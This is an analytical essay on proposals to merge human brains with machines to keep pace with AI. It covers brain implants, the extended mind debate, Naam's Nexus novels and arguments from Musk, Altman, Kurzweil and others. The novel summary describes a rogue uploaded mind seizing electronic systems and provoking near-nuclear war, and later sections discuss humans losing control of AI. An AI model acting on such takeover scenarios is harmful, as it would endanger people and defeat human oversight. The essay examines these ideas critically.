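# Merging with machines and enhancing humans to keep pace with artificial intelligence, with Ramez Naam's Nexus as an example

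## What it means to merge with a machine

Merging with machines means extending human minds with technology until a brain and a computer, or several brains, work as one thinking system. Some engineers, futurists and philosophers recommend it as a response to artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that AI will become superintelligent, or far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, and that people as they are now will then count for little. They propose enhancement, which is raising a healthy person's abilities above their normal level by changing the brain or connecting it to computers or other brains. Novelists have explored the idea too, as in Ramez Naam's trilogy *Nexus*, *Crux* and *Apex* (2012 to 2015), where people swallow a nanotechnology that networks their brains.

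People can merge with machines to different degrees. Someone typing questions to an AI system already forms a hybrid with it in a loose sense, since a human brain and an AI system are working together through a link. At the other extreme, the link would be so close that it would make little sense to ask whether the person or the machine had a particular thought. Success with loose hybrids is weak evidence that close ones would work, so it helps to order the kinds of merger by how closely each joins the brain to the machine.

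### From the keyboard to the upload

Outside tools connect to the brain only through the senses and the hands. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, helped by a computer he calls his "clerk". As the architect points and types, the computer redraws the hillside he is cutting into, looks up catalogue data, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

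Biological enhancement works inside the body without attaching a machine to the mind. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) proposed keeping astronauts awake with drugs they called psychic energizers, so that they would need no more than a few hours of sleep a day on a flight of a month or two. They cited tests in which efficiency tended to rise under this regime and thought extended use was entirely feasible.

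A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into signals for a computer, or stimulates the brain with signals from one. The review *Memory Prosthesis* describes a chip that did both in rats. Theodore Berger and colleagues used chemicals to break the connection between two areas of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories. Electrodes on one side of the break recorded the incoming activity, a mathematical model predicted how the cells on the other side should respond, and a second set of electrodes stimulated those cells to produce that response. On a memory task, rats with the broken connection succeeded in under 50 percent of trials without the chip and over 90 percent with it.

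A brain-to-brain interface records activity in one brain and uses it to stimulate another. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes experiments in which researchers derived stimulation patterns from the hippocampus of donor rats and delivered them to recipient rats, which then remembered better across delays that were new to them. Signals passed only from donor to recipient, which is far less than sharing a thought.

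An exocortex would be an artificial extension of the brain that works with it as the brain's own parts work with each other. Nobody has built one. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a simple example, a module that people plug into their brains when they need extra short-term memory.

Gradual replacement goes further. In a hypothetical case, surgeons replace a failing hippocampus with a chip, then do the same for each region that fails until no brain tissue remains. Uploading would have a similar result, by copying or moving the mind into a computer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, a page from a philosophy project that began around 1989, describes hybrid organisms that survive through their organization, whatever mixture of tissue and electronics carries it. Whether the original person also survives is a separate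 question.

This order is based on closeness to the brain, which is a poor guide to usefulness. Engelbart's clerk would help a working architect more than anything yet shown in a rat's hippocampus. A pill is also hard to place in this order, because it acts on the brain more directly than any keyboard but adds no machine.

### Restoring and enhancing

Most of these technologies could treat sick people or enhance healthy ones. The difference matters to the case for merging because restoring a lost ability doesn't help people keep pace with machines.

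A cochlear implant restores a deaf person's access to speech and everyday sound, usually in a coarser form than natural hearing. Its microphone and processor turn sound into electrical pulses, and a thin string of electrodes in the inner ear passes them to the hearing nerve, doing the job of sensory cells that no longer work. A memory implant that let a healthy student recall every page she had ever read would be an enhancement instead, but nothing like it exists.

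A device developed for treatment might later be used for enhancement. In a conference paper collected by Michałowska (2022) in *Crossing the Border of Humanity*, Woodrow Barfield gives the example of Berger's artificial hippocampus, which is meant to help people with Alzheimer's disease. A later version could alter or improve the memory of healthy people.

The researchers' vocabulary makes that step look shorter than it is. *Memory Prosthesis* calls the rat chip a "memory enhancement device", although the rats had brain damage and the chip made up for it. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* likewise states that this type of model can "restore and even enhance" memory processing in rodents, monkeys and humans. The human results are modest. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* reports a trial in which researchers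 computed stimulation patterns from each patient's own brain activity and applied them while the patient was taking in images. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and image category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes memory implants as "still largely exploratory".

Enhancement may also be harder in principle than repair. A repair tries to reproduce the activity a working brain would produce, and the rat chip succeeded by approximating it. An implant meant to outperform a healthy memory has no such pattern to copy, unless another brain supplies one.

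### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Almost everyone would agree that a chip doing the work of the hippocampus is part of its owner's mind. Clark and Chalmers asked why things outside the skull should not also count as part of the mind.

Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in her head, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future, use a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. If the implant's rotation counts as thinking, Clark and Chalmers argue, so should the button's, because the computation has the same structure and only its location differs. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 in the head. Players often press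 the button to find out whether the shape fits. The general principle is that when part of the world does a job that people would call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from a second, more contentious claim about beliefs. Clark and Chalmers argue for the second claim with the example of two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry explains his behaviour just as Inga's memory explains hers.

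Only some notebooks qualify. Otto's does because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically trusts what he finds. Clark and Chalmers list a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, but they doubt that belief requires it, because people may pick up beliefs through subliminal perception.

Clark and Chalmers answer objections mostly by pointing out that brains have the same faults. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, but Inga cannot consult her memory while asleep either. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. In response to the objection that Inga has a faster connection to her memory, they describe Lucy, whose memory has only a low-grade link to the rest of her brain because of a past accident. Lucy retrieves facts less efficiently, yet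 she clearly believes them. This matters for merger because Elon Musk and others argue for implants largely on grounds of speed. On Clark and Chalmers's account, a faster link would make Otto quicker without making the notebook's contents any more his own.

Critics, most prominently the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that the argument confuses causing thought with being part of it. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external component lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. But stopping the heart also lowers competence, and the heart does not think. Some critics add that symbols must have meaning in themselves to count as part of thought, as symbols in the brain do, while ink on paper has only the meaning readers give it.

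The heart example defeats any argument based on dependence alone. It is a weaker objection to the case of Otto, which rests on the notebook doing the same job as memory. The dispute is then about how similar the two jobs must be. Human memory blends and revises what it stores, and a notebook does neither. Someone who thinks blending and revising are essential to memory will exclude the notebook from Otto's mind, while someone who cares only about what guides him to 53rd Street will include it.

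### Whether a phone makes its owner a cyborg

A phone with an AI assistant meets the first two conditions for many people, because they carry it everywhere and can get an answer in seconds. Interruptions need not matter, by the reasoning about Otto's shower, but unlike a notebook, a phone depends on distant companies and networks. According to New Scientist, Clark worries about what happens to people who have extended themselves into online services when a power cut or cyberattack takes those services away.

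Trust is the harder condition to meet, because it requires a person to accept the assistant's output automatically. Margondai, Rader and colleagues argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that people should not do this with a language model, the kind of system behind these assistants. They cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, in which models mostly put their confidence at 80 to 100 percent whether or not they were right. Users who meet the condition by accepting the output unchecked also take on its errors, but if they check it, the assistant is "consulted, not extended". This obstacle may shrink, since checking becomes pointless once an assistant is reliable enough. Automatic trust would still leave people vulnerable to tampering, even when they rely on their own notes. In a 2019 University of Waterloo experiment described by New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words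 to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

Whether a phone counts as part of its owner's mind therefore depends largely on which part of the phone is in question. Its calendar and saved addresses closely resemble Otto's notebook, and the owner has likewise approved each entry. A new answer from the assistant is more like advice from a well-read colleague. Clark and Chalmers similarly judged in 1998 that certain computer files might qualify but that the Internet as a whole probably would not. Clark has since taken a broader view. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and in an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalized AI.

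Merging with a machine may be a matter of degree. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Richard Heersmink's list of ways a tool can be more or less integrated with its user. These include how intensely information flows between the two, how long the coupling lasts, how well the tool fits that particular person and how much it changes the person's thinking.

The last of these can be partly measured. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who had routinely used AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 22.4 percent, down from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. But only nineteen doctors took part, the patients before and after differed, and other measures of skill did not fall significantly. A much larger analysis, of 57 studies and over 400,000 older adults, found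 that people who used technology in general had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. It is too early to say that relying on an AI system weakens the brain.

In a loose enough sense, people are already cyborgs, as Musk likes to say. The introduction that Michałowska wrote with Steve Fuller and Steve Mann mentions authors who count a raft or boat as an extension of the body, which makes cyborgs more than a million years old. But a definition this broad gives no reason to expect that people will keep pace with AI.

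### The idea from 1960 to 1993

Clynes and Kline meant something narrower when they coined "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism. Their cyborg was a person with added components that regulate the body without conscious attention, so that it can live in a new environment such as space. One design would sense an astronaut's blood pressure, compare it with a reference value, and have an implanted pump release a drug to correct the difference. Versions of the pump already worked in rats. Automating this regulation would leave the astronaut free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". An automated insulin pump is closer to this idea than a smartphone is.

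In the same year, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider extended the idea of merging to thinking. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly", like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. When he tracked his working hours in 1957, he found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Computers could take over that work while people set the goals and judged the results, "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and said the 
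period of symbiosis before then might last 10 years or 500.

Two years later, Engelbart doubted that a lack of raw intelligence held people back. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods, so a better notation or working habit could matter as much as a better machine. He also recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added ability to pursue the next ones. Later hopes that enhanced people could keep up with self-improving machines depend on a similar loop.

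Unlike these proposals, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn wrote in October 1989, proposed joining one mind to another. It predicted that some people would connect their nervous systems directly and combine into "human super-beings", as cells had once combined into organisms, and would gain a kind of immortality by doing so. Joining had to be free, and each member's creative will had to survive inside the whole. Turchin and Joslyn expected only a small part of humanity to join. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete, which makes the choice to join less free. They admitted that their ideas about how this would happen were very abstract and vague.

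The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked merging with machines to the race with AI. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and named two broad routes, AI and what he called intelligence amplification. Intelligence amplification included better networks, better interfaces, teams of humans and computers, and direct links to the brain. He thought this route would be easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wrote that a brain link carrying even 100 bits per second (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options) would help stroke patients, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. He thought it would be far harder to add a fast channel to the brain's existing ones, and suggested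 experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplification was also the safer approach, but he could not. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human nature, and that a mind engineers built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one.

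## Nexus: the technology and the society Naam imagined

Ramez Naam's trilogy, *Nexus* (2012), *Crux* (2013) and *Apex* (2015), begins in 2040. It centers on a fear much like Vinge's, that an amplified human could be more dangerous than a machine built from scratch. Its most powerful character is a neuroscientist whose mind runs on a computer, and the people who finally confront her have used an illegal drug called Nexus to link their brains.

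Naam worked in software and advocated human enhancement before he wrote novels. He spent thirteen years at Microsoft, where his teams developed products including early versions of Outlook, Internet Explorer and the Bing search engine (Danaylov, 2015, *Ramez Naam on Apex, Science, Politics and Ethics*). His first book, the non-fiction *More Than Human* (2005), argued for biological enhancement. In SFFWorld's *Ramez Naam Interview*, he describes it as a reply to President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, which kept publishing reports against slowing ageing, boosting intelligence and genetically modifying people. He thought that was "crazy". His first novel grew out of his research for that book, as he explains in terribleminds' *Ten Questions About Crux by Ramez Naam* (2013).

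### How the drug works

A dose of Nexus is a small vial of silvery fluid. According to the astrophysicist Adam Frank in Central Florida Public Media's *Nexus*, its molecular machines cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, and coat the surfaces of the user's neurons. The user hallucinates while the machines map how those neurons connect, a stage called calibration. Afterward, the user starts to notice the thoughts and feelings of nearby people who have also taken the drug.

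Nexus devices detect neurons' activity, influence it, and exchange wireless signals with the devices in other people's heads, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Nexus continues in Crux by Ramez Naam* (2013). Because the devices can influence neurons, users can receive feelings as well as broadcast them. Nexus is therefore both a brain-computer interface and a brain-to-brain interface. Its range is short, but repeaters can carry the signal across a party and the internet can carry it anywhere.

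The street version, Nexus 3, wears off and gives only weak telepathy. Kaden "Kade" Lane, a graduate student in California, copies and improves it with his classmate Rangan Shankari and the neuroscientist Ilya Alexander. Their version, Nexus 5, stays in the brain permanently and accepts new programs. According to Boing Boing's *Nexus* (2012), they build a virtual machine (a simulated general-purpose computer) on top of the drug and run a small Linux-like operating system on it. A programmer can then write software that reads and changes brain activity without dealing with the molecules underneath, much as someone can write a phone app without understanding the chip. Most of the plot follows from this step, because anyone who can get software onto a person's brain can read and change its activity.

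Naam makes calibration much easier than it would be in reality. In 2017 he told the podcaster Kent Bye that two brains may encode the same concept differently, so a real device would have to calibrate itself to each brain, perhaps by observing it while the owner thought of a mountain and then a fish. In the novels one drug trip is enough. Rob, a reader on Goodreads, objects that the system "just seems to work flawlessly for everyone", and that a study of long-term effects comes up in *Apex* but leads nowhere. Children do take to Nexus more readily than adults, and those exposed in the womb are the most adept, which recalls Vinge's idea of letting a brain grow around its electrodes.

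### What people do with it

Some uses are personal. Kade and his friends can use Nexus to calm their nerves, gain confidence and speed up their reactions, according to Monsen and Grossberg (2020) in *Artificial intelligence, bioengineering, brain drugs, nanites, espionage, self-determination and mind control*. Rangan writes a program called "Bruce Lee" that lets Kade fight like an expert, but the professional soldiers he meets still mostly beat him.

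Sharing another person's perception is more striking than borrowing a skill. In *Crux*, bounty hunters ambush Kade and his friend Feng, a cloned and enhanced Chinese soldier. Kade experiences the fight through Feng's mind, where time slows and red lines mark the paths of bullets not yet fired. Kade receives Feng's trained way of seeing as well as the raw images, though Feng still does the fighting.

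Buddhist monks in Thailand go further and use Nexus to form a group mind, a single mind made up of several connected brains. They had reached this state through traditional meditation before Kade's software made it easy. In a passage quoted by The Kurzweil Library, a woman senses eleven other minds and her breathing synchronizes with theirs, but at this stage she can still distinguish each person's thoughts.

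The same access lets people hurt each other. Criminals steal bank codes from users' heads, sexually abuse users, and turn them into remote-controlled killers. The heroes also use the drug to torture Samantha Cataranes, a guest at one of their Nexus sessions, when they discover that she is a government agent, as Karen Burnham points out in Strange Horizons.

Watson Cole is a harder case. He is a former American soldier whose captors in Afghanistan used Nexus to make him understand their suffering. The experience convinces him that the drug could transform the world, and he becomes one of Kade's allies. But armed men did this to his brain while he was their prisoner. If a person cannot refuse to feel what others feel, empathy is hard to tell apart from coercion, even when the person is grateful afterwards.

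### The ban and the release

In Naam's United States, the Chandler Act prohibits this kind of research, and the Emerging Risks Directorate, a branch of Homeland Security, enforces the ban. The directorate can intern people without trial, and it enhances its own agents with the technologies it forbids to everyone else. But the fears behind the ban are well founded, because people have already used similar technology for what Boing Boing calls "neuroslavery", and cult leaders have infected their followers with viruses that make them worship. Samantha, known as Sam, joined the directorate after such a cult abused her as a child and her family died.

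In the first novel, the directorate catches Kade's group and forces him to spy on the Chinese neuroscientist Su-Yong Shu at a conference in Bangkok. She sees through him and tries to recruit him. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Nexus* describes his choice as one between the directorate, which wants to control Nexus, and Shu, who would use it to create a generation of posthumans (beings with abilities far outside the human range) and strike humanity first. Kade rejects both and releases the design and the software to the whole world. American intelligence staff fight the spread of the files for almost thirty-one hours before they give up on stopping it abroad.

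In *Crux*, a terrorist group called the Posthuman Liberation Front uses people under remote control to carry out assassinations. Readers later learn that the American government secretly created the group. Kade uses a back door, a hidden way into any copy of Nexus 5, to hunt people who abuse the technology. Shiva, a billionaire who is training linked children to work together as a supercomputer, wants the same back door so he can steer governments towards environmental and humanitarian goals.

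Kade has therefore given everyone the technology while keeping a key to everyone's mind. His motives are better than Shiva's methods, but he holds the same power. Anders Monsen had noticed this pattern in the first book. He wrote in a 2013 review, reprinted by Monsen and Grossberg, that many of Kade's friends share the government's belief "that some people know what is best for others".

### A rival mind that began as a person

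The great machine intelligence of the trilogy is Shu herself. As she was dying, molecular devices scanned her brain and recorded about a hundred billion neurons and the hundred trillion connections between them. A cluster of quantum computers then ran a mathematical model of them. Shu woke up as an upload, a mind running as software, and for a time she lived among other people by remotely controlling a clone of her old body.

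Naam has her explain her survival in one line: "What mattered was pattern, not substrate." This is patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. The plot depends on this view, because if the software were only a good imitation of a dead woman, her daughter Ling would be risking her life for something that wasn't her mother.

American agents kill the clone at the end of *Nexus*. In *Crux*, Chinese hardliners cut Shu off from the outside world and make her work on military projects. Without other minds or a body, she gradually goes insane. One reader on LibraryThing compares her to a prisoner in solitary confinement. She escapes by putting part of herself into eight-year-old Ling, whose brain has carried Nexus since before birth. Rocky (2015), in *Apex Review*, describes this fragment, the Avatar, as a single-minded aspect of Shu's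 hatred. Ling can only watch while it runs her body, so the closest union of human and machine in the trilogy leaves the human with no control.

Making the rival a former human also gives her motives that people can understand. She has suffered, and she wants revenge and freedom. One reader on Worlds Without End sees her as Naam's version of the beginning of an AI, but she is a poor model for an AI trained from scratch. Such a system might threaten people who had never wronged it, and it would have no earlier human self to recover.

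### How *Apex* ends

In *Apex* the Avatar sets out to take over the world's electronic systems, and its manipulations bring the United States and China to the edge of nuclear war. Mass protests break out in both countries. Demonstrators link their minds to resist the police more effectively, but the links also spread what the publisher, Penguin Random House, describes as "shockwaves of anger, rippling from mind to mind".

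Linked humans finally stop Shu by helping to repair her mind rather than by outsmarting her. In a passage quoted by Miles, a Goodreads reviewer, hundreds of thousands of people join through Nexus into a "meta-brain" that reaches Shu through Kade. Her software was meant to simulate a working brain, but errors had built up in it and driven her mad. The joined minds give her working brains to compare it with, "offering correction for the errors in her simulation code". They also show her compassion and remind her of joy, so that she can see some good in humanity before going to war with it.

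This ending is a weak precedent for keeping pace with AI for two reasons. First, Shu needs human brains because she is a damaged copy of one, and an AI system built differently might not need them. Second, the crowd relies on vast data centres to route the connections, sift the thoughts that people offer, and amplify the love and delight among them. Whoever programmed those filters decided which parts of humanity Shu would meet, and with other settings the network could have sent her the protesters' anger.

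Miles finds two opposed forms of posthuman life in the novel, one centred on a single ego and the other spread across many people. Naam clearly prefers the second. But he doesn't treat Shu as a monster to destroy, and one character warns that people who enslave or torture posthumans will "create the war that none of us can win". Reason's *Posthuman Page-Turner* summarizes the lesson as a warning to treat posthumans as one would like to be treated.

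### What Naam was asking, and what he made up

Naam told SFFWorld that *Nexus* is partly "a civil liberties novel", in which America's campaigns against drugs and terrorism have gotten out of control, and partly a story about how societies cope with disruptive technology. In *Re-Wiring the Brain*, an essay for the novel's publication day, he wrote that he was trying to explore whether society would embrace such a technology or ban it, and whether individuals would control it or be controlled through it. The Arab Spring and Occupy protests inspired parts of *Apex*.

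In Recursor.tv's *Delving into the Sci Fi Future with Ramez Naam (Part 1)*, Naam said he is "pro-freedom" and wanted to "inspire people to fight for freedom". But according to Flickering Myth, he also wanted every character to have good reasons for their actions, and added scenes for the ones readers were most likely to see as villains.

These aims differ from that of merging as a defence against AI. Naam mainly hopes that linking brains will help people communicate. He told Bye that people thrive because they can communicate and coordinate, and that more communication breeds more empathy. The novels cast doubt on that hope, since their characters use the same link to console, deceive and kill.

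Naam started from real experiments and invented a drug that goes far beyond them. In the afterword to *Nexus*, quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, he writes that to the best of his abilities "the science described in the science fiction is fully accurate". *Re-Wiring the Brain* calls the drug itself "definitely fictional", and Naam told Bye that having people swallow a vial was "a nice hand wave", because nobody yet knows what it would take to make that possible. These statements are consistent if the claim of accuracy applies only to the experiments.

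Naam acknowledged that real implants were far behind Nexus. One of his examples was Jens Naumann, a blind man whose brain implant let him see a grid of only 16 by 16 points. Another was a 2012 experiment at Wake Forest University, in which an implant learned activity patterns from monkeys' brains as they practised a task. The researchers then impaired the monkeys with cocaine. Switching on the implant reversed the impairment and even raised scores above their original level. This hints at enhancement more than restoring a lost ability does, but the experiment involved only one practised task. The implant also relied on patterns from the monkeys' own brains, so it didn't teach them anything new, which a "Bruce Lee" program would have to do.

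Naam also thought that high-quality implants would probably require opening the skull, and pointed to a proposal to thread carbon nanotubes through blood vessels instead. By the last book, *Apex*, he doubted his own dates. His afterword, also quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, says he would be "surprised" if brain interfaces came anywhere near Nexus by 2040. He expected uploading to take even longer. He told Bye that nothing in physics rules it out, but that no technology in sight could do it without slicing the brain very finely, and that he did not want to be the first test subject.

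### Critics and admirers

*Nexus* shared the 2014 Prometheus Award for libertarian science fiction, and *Apex* won the Philip K. Dick Award. But Burnham, an engineer who worked on NASA projects, told readers of Strange Horizons to skip *Nexus*. She had hoped for technology grounded in current developments and found "handwaved magical nanotech" instead. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* praised *Crux* for its neuroscientific realism. Both can be right, because Naam took care over what a brain interface might do but skipped over how anyone would build one. Burnham's complaint is more important for an argument about what people can achieve in time to keep pace with AI.

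Burnham also reads *Nexus* as an "Edisonade", a type of adventure story, dating from the nineteenth century, in which a young American inventor saves himself and his country through ingenuity. She observes that teams do real science, and that Kade's own team includes a better programmer and a more senior scientist. Even so, every faction competes for Kade, and he alone decides whether the world gets Nexus 5. Billions of people have to live with a technology that can take over minds because one graduate student thought they should have it, yet Naam treats the decision mainly as a test of Kade's character.

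Her charge about research ethics is hard to answer because the heroes run human trials of a permanent brain modification without oversight and treat them as a party. Readers who dislike the directorate may forget that Kade's experiments would also alarm any ordinary ethics committee.

Burnham also objects to the book's treatment of race and gender. Ilya is a theoretical neuroscientist who apparently cannot follow code. Shu owes her brilliance to being engineered and still needs Kade. Sam's history of rape serves as her motivation. Cole, who is black, gives everything so that a white hero can choose. The Thai monks soften the book's picture of Asia as a threat, but Burnham thinks they start to look like simple exoticism. She grants that Naam considers many aspects of the technology with nuance.

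Admirers value that nuance most. Boing Boing praises the "delicious, thoughtful moral ambiguity", and Kara.Reviews likes that the book avoids straw men and gives the sense that there may be no right answer about how to regulate Nexus. Even favourable readers have reservations about the writing. Miles calls the prose "dull, sloppy", and Jake Seliger's *Briefly noted* recommends *Nexus* for its plot rather than its sentences.

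Another complaint is that Naam left companies out of the trilogy, where the struggle is mainly between governments and hackers. He told Lightspeed that this was one of the most interesting comments he had received. His short story "Water" is set in an alternate version of the same world, where advertisers reach people through their implants. In 2017 Naam told Bye about Elon Musk's plans for a brain implant.

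## The argument for merging, premise by premise

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build that implant, and he hopes it will eventually let people keep up with AI. Other engineers, scientists and policy writers have argued along similar lines. Few of them list their assumptions, but the argument needs five:

1. AI will outperform unaided humans.
2. Humans who fall behind will lose their livelihood, their influence or their safety.
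3. Enhancement or merger can raise human ability fast enough to prevent this.
4. The result will still be human, or will still serve human ends.
5. No better response is available.

Little doubt remains about premise 1. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has thrown the field into disarray. Premises 3 and 4 raise long questions about whether a linked human could keep up with a machine working alone and whether the person would survive the merger. But testing premises 2 and 5 does not require knowing how good implants will become.

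### Three meanings of "keep pace"

The argument seems stronger than it is when "keep pace" changes meaning between premises. The phrase can mean that people stay economically useful, that they keep control of AI, or that human values persist whoever is in charge.

A person stays economically useful as long as an employer gets more from a human and an AI system together than from the AI system alone. A loose hybrid, in which the person works with the AI through a keyboard, may be enough for that. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, the policy analyst Dean Ball imagines one such hybrid, with everyone as the chief executive of a vast organization of AI workers, limited by the goals they choose and no longer by their technical skills. If humans ever have nothing to add to the AI's work, a faster connection will help only if it also enables them to contribute.

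Control also requires people to understand what an AI system is doing in time to stop it. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 analysis by niplav on the forum LessWrong, suggests that someone with a brain-computer interface might follow a system's reasoning as it happens and catch undesirable steps. But a merger can also be too close for control, because people who experience the machine's conclusions as their own will find it hard to check them. niplav quotes the blogger Tim Urban, who explained Musk's idea by imagining that when the AI solves a problem, its owner will think "Aha! I got it."

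An AI system that cared about what people care about might carry human values forward without a link to anyone's brain. A merger meant to preserve those values would have to be very close, because the human part must set the aims of the whole system even when the machine does nearly all the thinking. *Research direction*, a speculative proposal on LessWrong, describes one route to such a merger. Surgeons would put electrodes into a brain and connect them to an artificial neural network, which would learn to predict the brain's activity and to write activity back into it. Over time the mind might move into the computer, where its values could survive even if no biological human had a job or any influence.

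Success in one sense is therefore poor evidence of success in another. For example, an office worker who gets twice as much done with a chatbot hasn't gained any control over the company that trains it.

### Who argues for merging

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the closest merger. His book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) suggests injecting billions of nanobots into the bloodstream, which would enter the brain and implant electrodes, according to *We Are the Borg*, a review by the science writer Sam Kean in The American Scholar. Kurzweil predicts that by the late 2030s "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological". He also gives the example of IBM's Watson computer, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but whose third guess for an elected body with 736 members was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil concludes that Watson thought in a way quite alien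 to ours, and Kean asks why connecting a brain to something so alien would produce anything but a jumble.

Kurzweil has also conceded that merging might help only temporarily. A 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which a commenter quotes under niplav's analysis, attributes to him the view that linked brains would keep pace with AI for only a couple of additional decades. After that, the biological part would contribute almost nothing, so merging would gradually turn people into machines.

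Musk's argument for merging has mostly been about who controls AI. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he wants a "symbiosis" with AI so that governments and large corporations do not monopolize intelligence. He regards phones and computers as a "digital tertiary layer" that people already have on top of their own cognition, but he thinks their connection to it is too slow. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, describes Neuralink's long-term goal as raising people's capacity to communicate at high volume.

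He has since become less hopeful about control. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, a summary posted by SmokingJoe (2026), he told The Economist in July 2026 that he doubted humans would still be in charge in ten years, and compared the coming gap between AI and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees. Yet he still expects humans and machines to become one, as Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine. He no longer seems to expect merging to preserve human control, unless he thinks that only unmerged humans will lose it.

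In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for merging on safety grounds. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". But he used "merge" so loosely that it covered both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot. Befriending a chatbot is easy, and it is hard to see how it would prevent a war between species.

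*The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, raises a stranger problem for the "one team". Altman assumes that merging will leave a large and growing number of humans and machines. Novelists have often imagined that it would leave fewer, as in Greg Egan's story "Closer", where two lovers swap bodies and finally fuse into one being. If enough people fused, the team would have fewer and fewer members to care about each other.

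The neuroscientist Christof Koch was more worried about work and social order. In a 2017 essay for The Wall Street Journal, he called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and lasting devices for manipulating the brain. The journalist John Horgan replied in Scientific American with *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, which recounts an interview where Koch asked what would happen to 3.5 million American drivers once vehicles drove themselves. Koch doubted that they could all become programmers. He thought that devices outside the skull would not be enough, and that implants would have to reach individual neurons. Horgan mainly objects that nobody knows the code neurons use to represent thoughts. Koch had told him years earlier that there might be no universal code.

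Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, has the most explicit plan. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, from February 2024, he estimates that superintelligence is three to ten years away and proposes speeding up the development of brain-computer interfaces in response, which he calls bci/acc. He rules out uploading because it is an unsolved scientific problem. He would start with headsets and glasses that people want to buy anyway, for silent messaging or searching their own recordings, and expects users to demand faster connections until only implants can supply them. Millions or billions of people would have to take part. The early end of his range is February 2027, and the mass market he was counting on as a first step has barely begun.

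Ball's essay, also from early 2024, is the most cautious. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the information and complexity that AI will release, though he has earbuds and headsets in mind more than surgery. He admits that nobody knows whether any of it will be enough, but warns that humans "may well lose our primacy if we do not try". He also wants each person to decide for themselves, and he worries most that opting out may prove impossible.

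### What falling behind would cost

Advocates often confuse falling behind AI with falling behind other people. In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a speaker named Phoenix predicts that "someone you work with will get it first" and that others will resist implants for a while, as they did smartphones, and then give in. Adoption may well happen this way, but that offers little support for premise 2. If everyone in an office gets the same implant, nobody has gained on their colleagues, and the AI systems have improved in the meantime.

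People who lose their economic usefulness also need not lose their livelihood. Children and pensioners live on what others produce, and a rich enough society could support everyone this way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a "universal high income" might work in the short term. He doubted it would last, because political arrangements eventually change. People who no longer produce anything would depend on whoever governs next.

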